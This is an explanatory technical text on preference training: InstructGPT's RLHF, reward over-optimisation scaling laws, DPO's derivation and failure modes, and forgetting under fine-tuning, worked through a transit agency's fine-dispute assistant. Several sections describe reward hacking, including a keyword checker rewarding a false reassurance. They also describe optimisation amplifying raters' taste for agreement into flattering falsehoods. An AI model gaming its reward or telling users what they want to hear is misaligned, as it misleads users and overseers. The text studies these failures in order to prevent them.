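In 2022, InstructGPT established the sequence of fine-tuning on demonstrations, training a reward model, and optimising against it with PPO. About 40 contractors supplied the data. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on responses to 33,000 prompts and ran PPO on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter language model, because training a reward model that large could be unstable.

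The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, the base model, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A model trained with the full InstructGPT recipe won 73% of comparisons against a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations, so preference training contributed much of the improvement.

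In tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when users asked it to be respectful, but more when they asked for toxic text. It was no less biased than GPT-3.

Training with PPO also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they mixed in updates on pretraining text, adding a term to the objective:

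γ × average log π(pretraining text)

where γ sets the weight of these updates. This reduced the losses on every affected benchmark and lifted one score, on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, above GPT-3's. The model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests, DROP and SQuAD. Raising β instead worked less well. It cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the scores on the two reading tests.

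### AI feedback and written principles

Current training methods no longer depend only on human comparisons. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems whose rewards come from people, written rules or automatic checks.

With AI feedback, a language model compares the responses, usually by following written criteria. This is faster and cheaper than hiring raters. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that training then optimises for one model's approximation of human values, and the trained model inherits that model's blind spots. The agency could have two staff members label the same 200 pairs and check whether the AI judge agrees with them as often as they agree with each other.

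Some developers publish the principles they want their models to follow. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists the Spec's core values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The Spec also directs the model not to tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

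*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Spec warning that a model fails its users if it "optimizes for immediate approval" or privately decides what they "really" want. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but the user decides whether to send it. In the case of the fine, the model would similarly tell the rider that it is still unpaid and explain how to dispute it.

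Principles affect a model's weights only through the training data or rewards that developers derive from them. Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the Spec's added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The agency's comparisons could have the same weakness if every rejected reply is plainly rude or false.

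### Checkable rewards

A program can sometimes replace the reward model, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program might run the model's code against tests or compare the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known result. This trains the model for correctness rather than human preference. The agency could use its journey planner to give a reward of 1 to a valid route and 0 to any other.

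Part of a reply about the fine can also be checked against the account record. But a program that only looks for the word "unpaid" would reward the false reply "You're right, the fine is no longer unpaid." It also wouldn't check whether the reply was polite or told the rider how to appeal. Wang and colleagues describe a related problem in reasoning tasks, where checking only the final answer gives the same reward to a sound argument and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Even with an accurate checker, the agency is still responsible for everything the checker doesn't cover.

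### When a higher reward means a worse answer

The main danger in RLHF is over-optimisation, also known as reward hacking. As training continues, the reward model's score keeps rising, but human ratings of the answers level off and then fall.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without collecting huge numbers of human judgments. They replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they called "gold" rewards. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, mostly on 90,000 of these pairs. Finally, they optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

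They used both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores followed

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

PPO: R = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score at d = 2, a divergence of 4. By d = 4, the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

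Random error in the reward model explains part of the shortfall. If half of the variation in its scores is error, a response that scores 2 points above average is really only 1 point better. Such error slows improvement, but in Gao and colleagues' simple model it can't make the gold score fall. The decline probably comes from pushing the language model towards text unlike anything the reward model trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues mention that models in other InstructGPT experiments wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

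Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Making four passes over the same data did not improve the gold score, but using four times as much data improved it substantially.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds a rule for how far to optimise with a given amount of data. In it, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

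gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation has no reliable information to work with. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by only about 2.3.

More data also brings diminishing returns. If the formula held exactly, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would increase the gain by just 22%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted closely, even after they added noise that changed a third of the labels. For their smallest reward model, however, a gain proportional to log M fitted almost equally well. They selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, so nobody yet knows how well the rule describes full reinforcement learning with human raters.

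### Signs of over-optimisation and what to do about it

Staff can't detect the problem from the reward score, because it rises in both good and bad runs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review from 2026, lists repetition, wordiness and exaggerated style as typical symptoms. The agency should save the model at regular intervals and plot its reward, KL divergence and average answer length. Staff should also compare each saved version's answers with the starting model's, without knowing which is which. If the reward rises from 1.5 to 2.0 but the win rate against the starting model falls from 68% to 61%, the agency should go back to the earlier version.

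A stronger KL penalty is the usual remedy, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it acted only like early stopping. At any given divergence, models trained with the penalty had no higher gold scores than models trained without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Collecting new comparisons during training addresses the cause more directly. Raters judge the partly trained model's answers, and the agency fits a new reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds add b × d × log k to the final gold score if each round covers an equal share of the distance. They did not test this. New rounds also wouldn't remove the random error that makes actual improvement slower than the rise in reward.

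Combining reward models is another option. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes earlier work that averaged the weights of several reward models to smooth out their individual errors. Averaging can't remove an error that all the models share, such as one they learned from the same raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which do without a separate reward model, and that correcting for length did not eliminate it.

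### How raters' taste for agreement becomes flattery

A reward model that accurately predicts its raters' choices can also cause harm, because optimising against it can greatly amplify a mild preference. Suppose raters compare replies that agree with a rider with replies that don't, and choose agreement 60% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, this gives a reward gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference model agrees half the time, the optimum agrees 69% of the time with β = 0.5 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1.

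More comparisons from the same raters would only measure that preference more precisely. Gao and colleagues' experiments leave out this source of failure because they treat the gold model's labels as correct by definition. The agency has to change what the raters see and what it asks of them. Raters who read only the conversation can't know whether the rider is right, and the agreeable reply will often look kinder to them. If they also see the account record, they can tell when that reply is false. Some of the riders should be right about their fines, as in the agency's earlier tests.

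Instructions to raters can also give a model other habits. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they told contractors to reward humility about what the model knows.

### Whose preferences the model learns

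Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow group of people shaped their model's training. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases, and customers supplied most of the prompts. For much of the project, those customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees.

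The researchers tested whether the results applied to other people by hiring new contractors who had supplied no training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. Reward models trained on four groups of contractors also predicted a fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. This is evidence against simple overfitting to individuals, but the new contractors came from the same companies as the old ones, so it is weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

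A single reward score also hides disagreement. Suppose 60% of riders prefer a brief route and 40% want every step. The reward gap is again 0.41, and with β = 0.1, optimisation would take a model from giving each kind of answer half the time to giving the brief one 98% of the time. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one rater, which made such splits hard to detect. Ouyang and colleagues suggest training models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups, and giving more weight to the people an answer affects most.

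Choosing raters partly means deciding who has authority over the model's behaviour. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an order of authority in the Model Spec in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. The agency could likewise require replies to match the account record and let riders' comparisons settle tone and length. It should recruit some raters who use screen readers, travel at night or speak little English, and have several people judge the same pairs. Reporting the reward model's accuracy for each group of raters would show whose choices it predicts badly.

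## DPO: training on preferences without a reward model

For the disputed fine, direct preference optimization (DPO) would replace both stages of RLHF with a single loss on the agency's preference pairs. This loss is almost as simple as the one for instruction tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived it from the RLHF objective.

### Deriving the loss

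The derivation starts from the RLHF optimum:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues solve this equation for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, but it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Let y_w be the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels β log Z(x):

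r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

The two-reply example from RLHF confirms this. With β = 0.5, the truthful reply's probability rose from 0.2 to 0.65 and the false reply's fell from 0.8 to 0.35. The right-hand side is 0.5 × (1.18 + 0.82) = 1, which matches the reward gap.

The last step replaces the unknown π* with the model in training, π, and maximises the probability that Bradley–Terry gives to the raters' choices:

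loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the reward-model loss with β log(π / π_ref), called the implicit reward, in place of a separate score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any preferences Bradley–Terry can describe, some probability distribution over responses matches them, so the substitution rules out none of those preferences. The proof assumes that π can be any distribution, but a real network can represent only some distributions.

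### β, the reference model and the pairs

Each training step computes the log-probabilities of both responses and compares them with the reference model's. It then updates the weights to raise the log-probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one, scaled by β × σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). At the start, the two implicit rewards are equal and the σ term is 0.5. Once the preferred response's implicit reward is 3 higher, the term is below 0.05, so training concentrates on pairs the model still ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

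**β sets how far probabilities must move to match a preference.** If raters choose the truthful reply 60% of the time, the reward gap is 0.405. The model matches it when the difference in square brackets reaches 4.05 with β = 0.1, or 0.81 with β = 0.5. So a smaller β allows more movement, as in RLHF. However, most pairs have only one label, and for a single pair with a fixed winner, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows and never reaches a minimum. How far the model moves then depends in large part on the learning rate, the number of epochs and conflicting labels on similar pairs.

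**The reference model is normally the instruction-tuned model that wrote the responses.** If another model wrote them, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred responses and using the result as the reference. Because the pairs are fixed, the agency can compute the reference log-probabilities once and save them.

**The pairs should show mistakes the model makes.** *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains research agents, sampled several attempts at each task from its own supervised model. It paired each of the two highest-scoring attempts with each of the two lowest, giving four pairs per task, then dropped pairs with equal scores, which left about 21,000. The agency could do the same with its replies about fines, using the account record to decide which are truthful.

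### How the loss can fall while the good answer becomes less likely

The loss can fall even when the truthful reply becomes less likely, because it depends only on the difference between the changes in the two replies' log-probabilities. Suppose that β = 0.1 and that training lowers the truthful reply's log-probability by 1 and the false reply's by 5. The difference is −1 − (−5) = 4, so the loss is −log σ(0.1 × 4) = 0.513, down from 0.693 at the start, although the truthful reply now has only 37% of its original probability.

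The probability that these two replies lose goes to other replies. If the truthful reply began at 0.20 and the false one at 0.50, they end at about 0.074 and 0.003, and all other replies together rise from 0.30 to 0.92. Some of those might be good paraphrases of the truthful reply, and others might promise the rider a refund. Neither kind appears in the pair, so the loss is the same whichever kind gains the probability.

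*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, but the paper shows that it can be catastrophic even after training on a single prompt with one-token responses. The effect is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works that report it, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred responses lost probability on both training and test data. One likely cause is pairing responses with similar meanings, because the update that lowers the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of similar responses, including the preferred one.

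According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a training step raises a response's probability, to a close approximation, if the response wins comparisons more often than the model's implicit rewards predict, and lowers it if the response wins less often. A response that wins 80% of its comparisons can therefore lose probability if the implicit rewards predict 90%.

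Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, construct an extreme case in which a model can minimize the DPO loss while mostly producing a response that appears nowhere in the data. The reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third response zero, and the first is preferred to the second in the only training pair. A model that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 reaches the lowest possible DPO loss. The RLHF optimum could never give the third response any probability, because its KL penalty covers everything the model might write, whereas DPO compares the model with the reference only on the responses in the pairs.

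The agency should therefore plot the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses separately, and read fresh samples from each saved version of the model. If the log-probabilities of the preferred responses fall sharply, it can add the ordinary instruction-tuning loss on those responses, or use DPO-Positive, a variant that penalises the model when a preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model.

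### How the loss can fall while the bad answer stays on top

Now suppose the reference model gives the truthful reply a log-probability of −30 and the false reply −20, and training moves them to −28 and −22. The changes are +2 and −2, so the difference between them is again 4 and the loss again falls to 0.513. This time the truthful reply has become more likely, but the false reply is still about 400 times as probable as the truthful one, down from about 22,000 times. Training software that reports how often the preferred response has the higher implicit reward would count this pair as a success.

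Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build their analysis on such cases. They write δ for log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x), which is positive when the model favours the preferred response. At the RLHF optimum,

δ* = δ_ref + (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / β

In the example δ_ref is −10. If the reward gap is 0.4, δ* is −10 + 0.4 / 0.1 = −6, so the RLHF optimum also favours the false reply. The gap would have to exceed 1 for it to favour the truthful one. Assuming that preferences follow Bradley–Terry, Yang and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if δ* is positive for every pair in the data. Where the condition fails, they argue, RLHF converges to a negative δ* while DPO keeps increasing δ.

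This conclusion depends on the proof counting only the winning label for a pair that violates the condition, so that a wider gap always lowers the DPO loss. The same argument would apply to a pair that satisfies the condition. If labels vary as Bradley–Terry predicts, and the truthful reply wins about 60% of the time, the expected DPO loss is lowest when δ has risen by exactly 4, from −10 to −6, which is the RLHF optimum. The substitution in DPO's derivation is valid whatever the sign of δ*, as acknowledged in an appendix to the paper. The theorem therefore describes what can happen with one fixed label per pair and doesn't refute the original derivation.

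DPO can still have trouble reversing a strong preference in the reference model. With β = 0.1 and δ_ref = −10, the σ term that scales the update falls from 0.5 to 0.27 by the time the two replies are equally likely. With δ_ref = −50, it falls to 0.007 by that point, and training on that pair has almost stopped.

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct with β = 0.1. That figure probably overstates the problem, because long responses have low log-probabilities even when they are good. If the truthful reply has 60 tokens and the false one 20, log-probabilities of −30 and −20 average −0.5 and −1 per token, so the truthful reply is the more natural text despite its lower total. The reward gaps also averaged only about 0.02, which under Bradley–Terry would mean that raters chose the preferred response 50.5% of the time. The reward scores may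 have been on a different scale from the one the formula needs.

Their repair, constrained preference optimization (CPO), subtracts a margin inside the loss:

loss = −log σ(β(δ − δ_ref) − γ × [1 / π_ref(y_w | x) + 1 / π_ref(y_l | x)])

The preferred response must then gain more probability relative to the rejected one before the loss becomes small. Anyone who implements this should check how the published code scales the probabilities, because 1 / π_ref is about 11 trillion for a whole response with a log-probability of −30.

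On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons, DPO 28.9% and the starting model 19.2%. The difference between CPO and DPO was larger when Yang and colleagues made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the data. On AlpacaEval 2, another test of chat answers, the length-corrected win rate was then 17.2% for DPO and 27.6% for CPO. This supports their claim that DPO depends on a good reference model. All these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model.

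### When the model cannot represent the ideal policy

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) raises a different objection, which applies even with unlimited comparisons, perfect Bradley–Terry labels and exact minimisation of the loss. A network with limited flexibility may be unable to make one response more likely without making another less likely. DPO then cannot fit every comparison exactly, and which ones it fits best depends on how often each type of pair appears.

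Their example has three responses and a model with one adjustable number, θ. In transit terms, reply A says that the fine is unpaid, B also explains how to appeal, and C is the false reassurance. Their rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model's probabilities are proportional to e^θ for A, e^−θ for B and 1 for C, so making A more likely makes B less likely. Training starts at θ = 0. With β = 10, the results are:

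| | Reward | Start | DPO, nearly all pairs compare A with C | DPO, nearly all pairs compare A with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fine unpaid | 2 | 33.3% | 36.7% | 31.7% |
| B: unpaid, and how to appeal | 3 | 33.3% | 30.1% | 35.0% |
| C: false reassurance | 1 | 33.3% | 33.2% | 33.3% |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.02 |

When the data mostly compare A with C, DPO raises θ to put A ahead of C, which makes B, the best reply, less likely. The average reward ends below its starting value even though every label is correct. RLHF with an accurate reward model optimises the average reward directly, so it would end up very close to the last column whichever pairs were common. This problem with DPO should concern the agency, because most of its pairs would compare a truthful reply with a false one, and few would compare two truthful replies.

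AuxDPO fixes this by adding an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response during training. A penalty confines these numbers to changes that wouldn't alter the RLHF solution. In the example, they can raise the rewards of A and B together relative to C's but can't change the gap between A and B. They account for the comparisons of A with C, so θ can fit the comparisons of A with B. The analysis assumes a large β, which keeps the model close enough to its starting point for a linear approximation to hold.

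Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions. It answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. Their main tests compared AuxDPO only with DPO and two DPO variants, so they don't show whether AuxDPO matches RLHF in practice.

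A one-parameter model is far more restricted than a network with billions of weights. The danger is more realistic if the agency freezes most layers or uses a small adapter. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method has the advantage when either model is too limited, assuming unlimited data:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
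|---|---|---|
| **Language model can represent the ideal policy** | Both reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| **Language model cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

They checked this with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on safety data, treating an existing reward model's scores as the true rewards. When they froze the first half of the language model's layers and kept the reward model perfect, RLHF did better than an online version of DPO. When they weakened the reward model and trained the whole language model, DPO did better.

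RLHF has a further advantage when preference data is limited. A reward model only has to score a finished reply, but DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so the model must also learn how each token affects the reward still to come. For a two-token task where only k of d features matter, Shi and colleagues prove that a reward model's error can shrink like k log d / n with n comparisons, while DPO's shrinks only like d / n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the numerators are about 345 and 1,000. With 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons, GPT-2 Large also learned preferences more accurately when trained as a reward model than when trained with DPO, and the gap was larger with less data.

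### DPO against PPO in 2024

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO on summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues disputed this the following year after tuning PPO more carefully, using larger batches, normalising the advantages and slowly updating the reference model towards the model being trained. Iterative DPO, in the table below, repeatedly generates new responses, labels them and trains again.

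| Test | Before | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Introductory coding problems, Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition coding problems, Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In the safety experiments, DPO and iterative DPO both made answers less helpful than the starting model's, whereas PPO made them more helpful. When DPO started from a model tuned on general instructions, it produced safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning that model on safe responses first raised the figure to 71.8%, and also removing preference pairs whose two responses had the same safety label raised it to 95.8%.

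On programming competition problems, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. Xu and colleagues had trained it on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, which may have been quite unlike its own attempts. PPO's reward was based on a program's test results, so the coding results are little evidence of how the two methods compare when the reward model is unreliable. The difference was smaller in ordinary dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied.

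In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with each method on the same five datasets and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It was 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 points higher in safety, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

The choice of data mattered much more. Across the preference datasets tested, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before. The worst dataset contained votes from users of a public chatbot site, and training on it cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The best had separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. None of the datasets changed the factual knowledge score by more than about a point, so DPO on ordinary preference data is unlikely to teach the assistant the agency's timetable.

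### Newer comparisons

Studies from 2025 and 2026 don't show a consistent winner. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trained small models with several methods and scored them in eight categories, including mathematics, coding and writing. The averages were:

| Model | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.94 | 4.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.23 | 6.36 |

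PPO scores higher on the first model and DPO on the second, and most of the changes from the starting model are also small. One variant, ORPO, which combines supervised and preference training, did badly on the Llama model, lowering its average to 2.12, but hardly changed SmolLM's. Whichever method the agency picks, a bad run can lower scores by far more than the usual difference between DPO and PPO.

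*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reconciles the earlier results by looking at the preference pairs. DPO does well when the pairs are good and cover the kinds of answers the model might give. PPO has the advantage when the model must find good answers outside the pairs. This fits the coding results, since a pair shows only two programs but a test suite can score any program the model writes.

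### What DPO saves

DPO's main advantage is that it takes less compute than PPO. Unlike PPO, it needs no reward or value model and skips the slow step of generating new text during training. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, PPO training takes four to eight times as much compute as DPO. *OffSeeker* uses DPO so that agents don't have to carry out long research tasks during training.

PPO is also easier to get wrong. Xu and colleagues' PPO run with a small batch and none of their improvements cut the score on introductory coding problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, but PPO reached 44.4% once they had tuned it. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO avoids the noise of estimating rewards from single samples and can use responses from any source, but that lowering its loss doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement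 Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that DPO is sensitive to wrong labels, so developers usually reserve it for clean data and models that already behave fairly well.

This makes DPO a convenient middle stage in open recipes such as OLMo 3's.

### Length bias

DPO can reward length because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Raising a reply's log-probability by 4 takes an average increase of 0.02 per token if the reply has 200 tokens, but 0.2 if it has 20. If raters also tend to choose longer answers, the model can lower its loss by learning to write longer answers.

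SimPO, a variant from 2024, replaces the sum with an average and drops the reference model. For responses of lengths |y_w| and |y_l|, its loss is

loss = −log σ((β / |y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ)

where γ is a margin by which the preferred response should lead. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, SimPO had a length-corrected win rate of 25.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO 25.1%. SimPO's answers were also about 5% shorter. But removing the reference model also removes the link to RLHF's KL penalty, so nothing in the loss ties the model to its starting point.

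DPO doesn't always make answers longer. In the same comparison, it reduced their average length from 1,972 to 1,896. Another method, contrastive preference optimization, raised the length to 2,169, and its win rate fell from 18.9% to 16.0% after correction for length. Before training, the agency can check how often the preferred reply in its data is the longer one. If that happens in 80% of pairs, the agency should add pairs in which a short truthful reply beats a long evasive one.

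### Online DPO

Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, which becomes less relevant as the model's own answers change. Online DPO keeps producing new pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the cycle:

1. The current model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
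4. The model trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, and the cycle starts again.

This again requires a reward model and the slow generation of text, though not PPO's value model. It also lets training correct the model's new mistakes. In the first worked case, where most of the lost probability went to other replies, a new round of sampling would put some of those replies into pairs.

Fresh pairs don't always help. *CroCo* (2026) compared standard and online DPO on Danish tasks, using a 9-billion-parameter model and the same reward model. Standard DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 points and held the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and varied more. The paper's explanation is that online training keeps optimising against the reward model's errors, as PPO can, whereas standard DPO uses the reward model's scores only once, to label the data.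 This is plausible, but the evidence is limited to one model and one language, and new rounds helped a great deal in Xu and colleagues' safety tests. Shi and colleagues' theory allows for either result. Online sampling can beat both RLHF and standard DPO in some cases, but it can't make up for a language model that is unable to represent a good policy.

A cheaper compromise is to generate one batch of responses from the current model, label them before training, and mix them with existing pairs, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) does. The agency could repeat this two or three times and have staff check the labels each round.

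### Which one to use

DPO suits a project where the model already gives good answers some of the time, the pairs cover its usual mistakes and the team has little experience with reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues describe training on fixed preference data as mostly reshaping behaviour the model can already produce. The disputed fine fits that description, since 30 of 100 replies in the agency's tests were already truthful. Staff can also label pairs reliably by checking the account record. The agency should include comparisons between two truthful replies, so that the data also records which truthful reply is better.

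RLHF is worth the extra work when new answers can be scored reliably, as with code tests or the agency's journey planner. It is also worth it when a project has few comparisons but many unlabelled prompts, because a reward model may learn more from those comparisons and can then score new responses to all the prompts. The team needs enough computing power for several runs, since the first PPO settings may well make the model worse.

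For questions about the fine, the agency can try DPO first and test the assistant on new claims from riders, including some that are correct. It should sample replies and count the truthful ones, because the loss can fall to 0.513 in both worked cases without the assistant becoming reliable. If DPO raises the truthful share from 30% to 95% and results on the other tests stay about the same, the agency has little reason to build a PPO pipeline.

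## What each later change does to earlier ones

Training the assistant on preference pairs about fines could undo the fare edit, even if none of the pairs mentions a fare. Instruction tuning, preference training and edits such as ROME all change the same weights, and the loss for each mostly measures performance on its own task. Retrieval avoids this problem because it doesn't change the weights.

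Later training can undo a ROME edit without changing the edited matrix. In the ROME example, the edited matrix [[1.2, 0.8], [0, 1]] turned the key (1, 1) into the value (2, 1). If later training changes an earlier layer so that the same question produces the key (1, 0.5), the output becomes (1.6, 0.5), which may no longer lead to the new fare. Editing last avoids this because the software computes the edit from the final weights, but the edit can damage what the earlier training achieved.

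### Forgetting under supervised and reinforcement learning

The experiments with unknown facts showed that instruction tuning can cause forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning causes as much.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot, to pick up a can. The language models learned each task either from correct demonstrations or through GRPO, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. The researchers then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including IFEval and a coding test, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

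Training settings also affect forgetting, so the comparison used dozens of models trained with each method and looked at the best trade-offs between new-task accuracy and forgetting. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on other tasks nearly unchanged, while supervised tuning lowered them, most sharply in mathematics. Supervised tuning on chemistry had the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

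Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task. They took a small network that could classify handwritten digits as odd or even and recognise clothing, trained it further on the digits alone, and measured what it forgot about clothing. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. The agency can measure this divergence on its conversations about fines without listing everything the model might forget.

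A small example shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay closer to the old model than supervised tuning does. Suppose a question has two correct answers, bus 14 and bus 9, and the old model gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, with the remaining 0.5 on wrong routes. Rewarding any correct route can remove the wrong ones and keep the ratio between the correct ones, which gives 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence of the new model from the old is then ln 2, or 0.69. If every demonstration uses bus 9, supervised tuning also removes the wrong routes, but it pushes the probability of bus 9 towards 1 and the divergence towards ln 10, or 2.30.

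Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with rewards of 1 and 0, reinforcement learning converges to the always-correct model that is closest to the starting model. The proof assumes conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. Supervised tuning can also keep a model close to where it started, given suitable data. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the digit network on labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible, it forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning.

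### Isolating on-policy data

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised tuning in two ways that could explain the result. It uses on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model in training, and it usually learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by comparing four methods on the chemistry task:

| Source of the answers | Learns from correct answers only | Learns from correct and wrong answers |
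|---|---|---|
| The model in training | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| A fixed set from other models | Supervised tuning | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to supervised tuning on whichever of the model's latest answers are correct. It preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO did, whereas SimPO's effect on them resembled that of ordinary supervised tuning. On-policy data therefore explains the better retention in this test, and the agency can't assume that DPO on a fixed set of pairs causes little forgetting. However, the experiment didn't include DPO, whose reference model might keep it closer to its starting point than SimPO.

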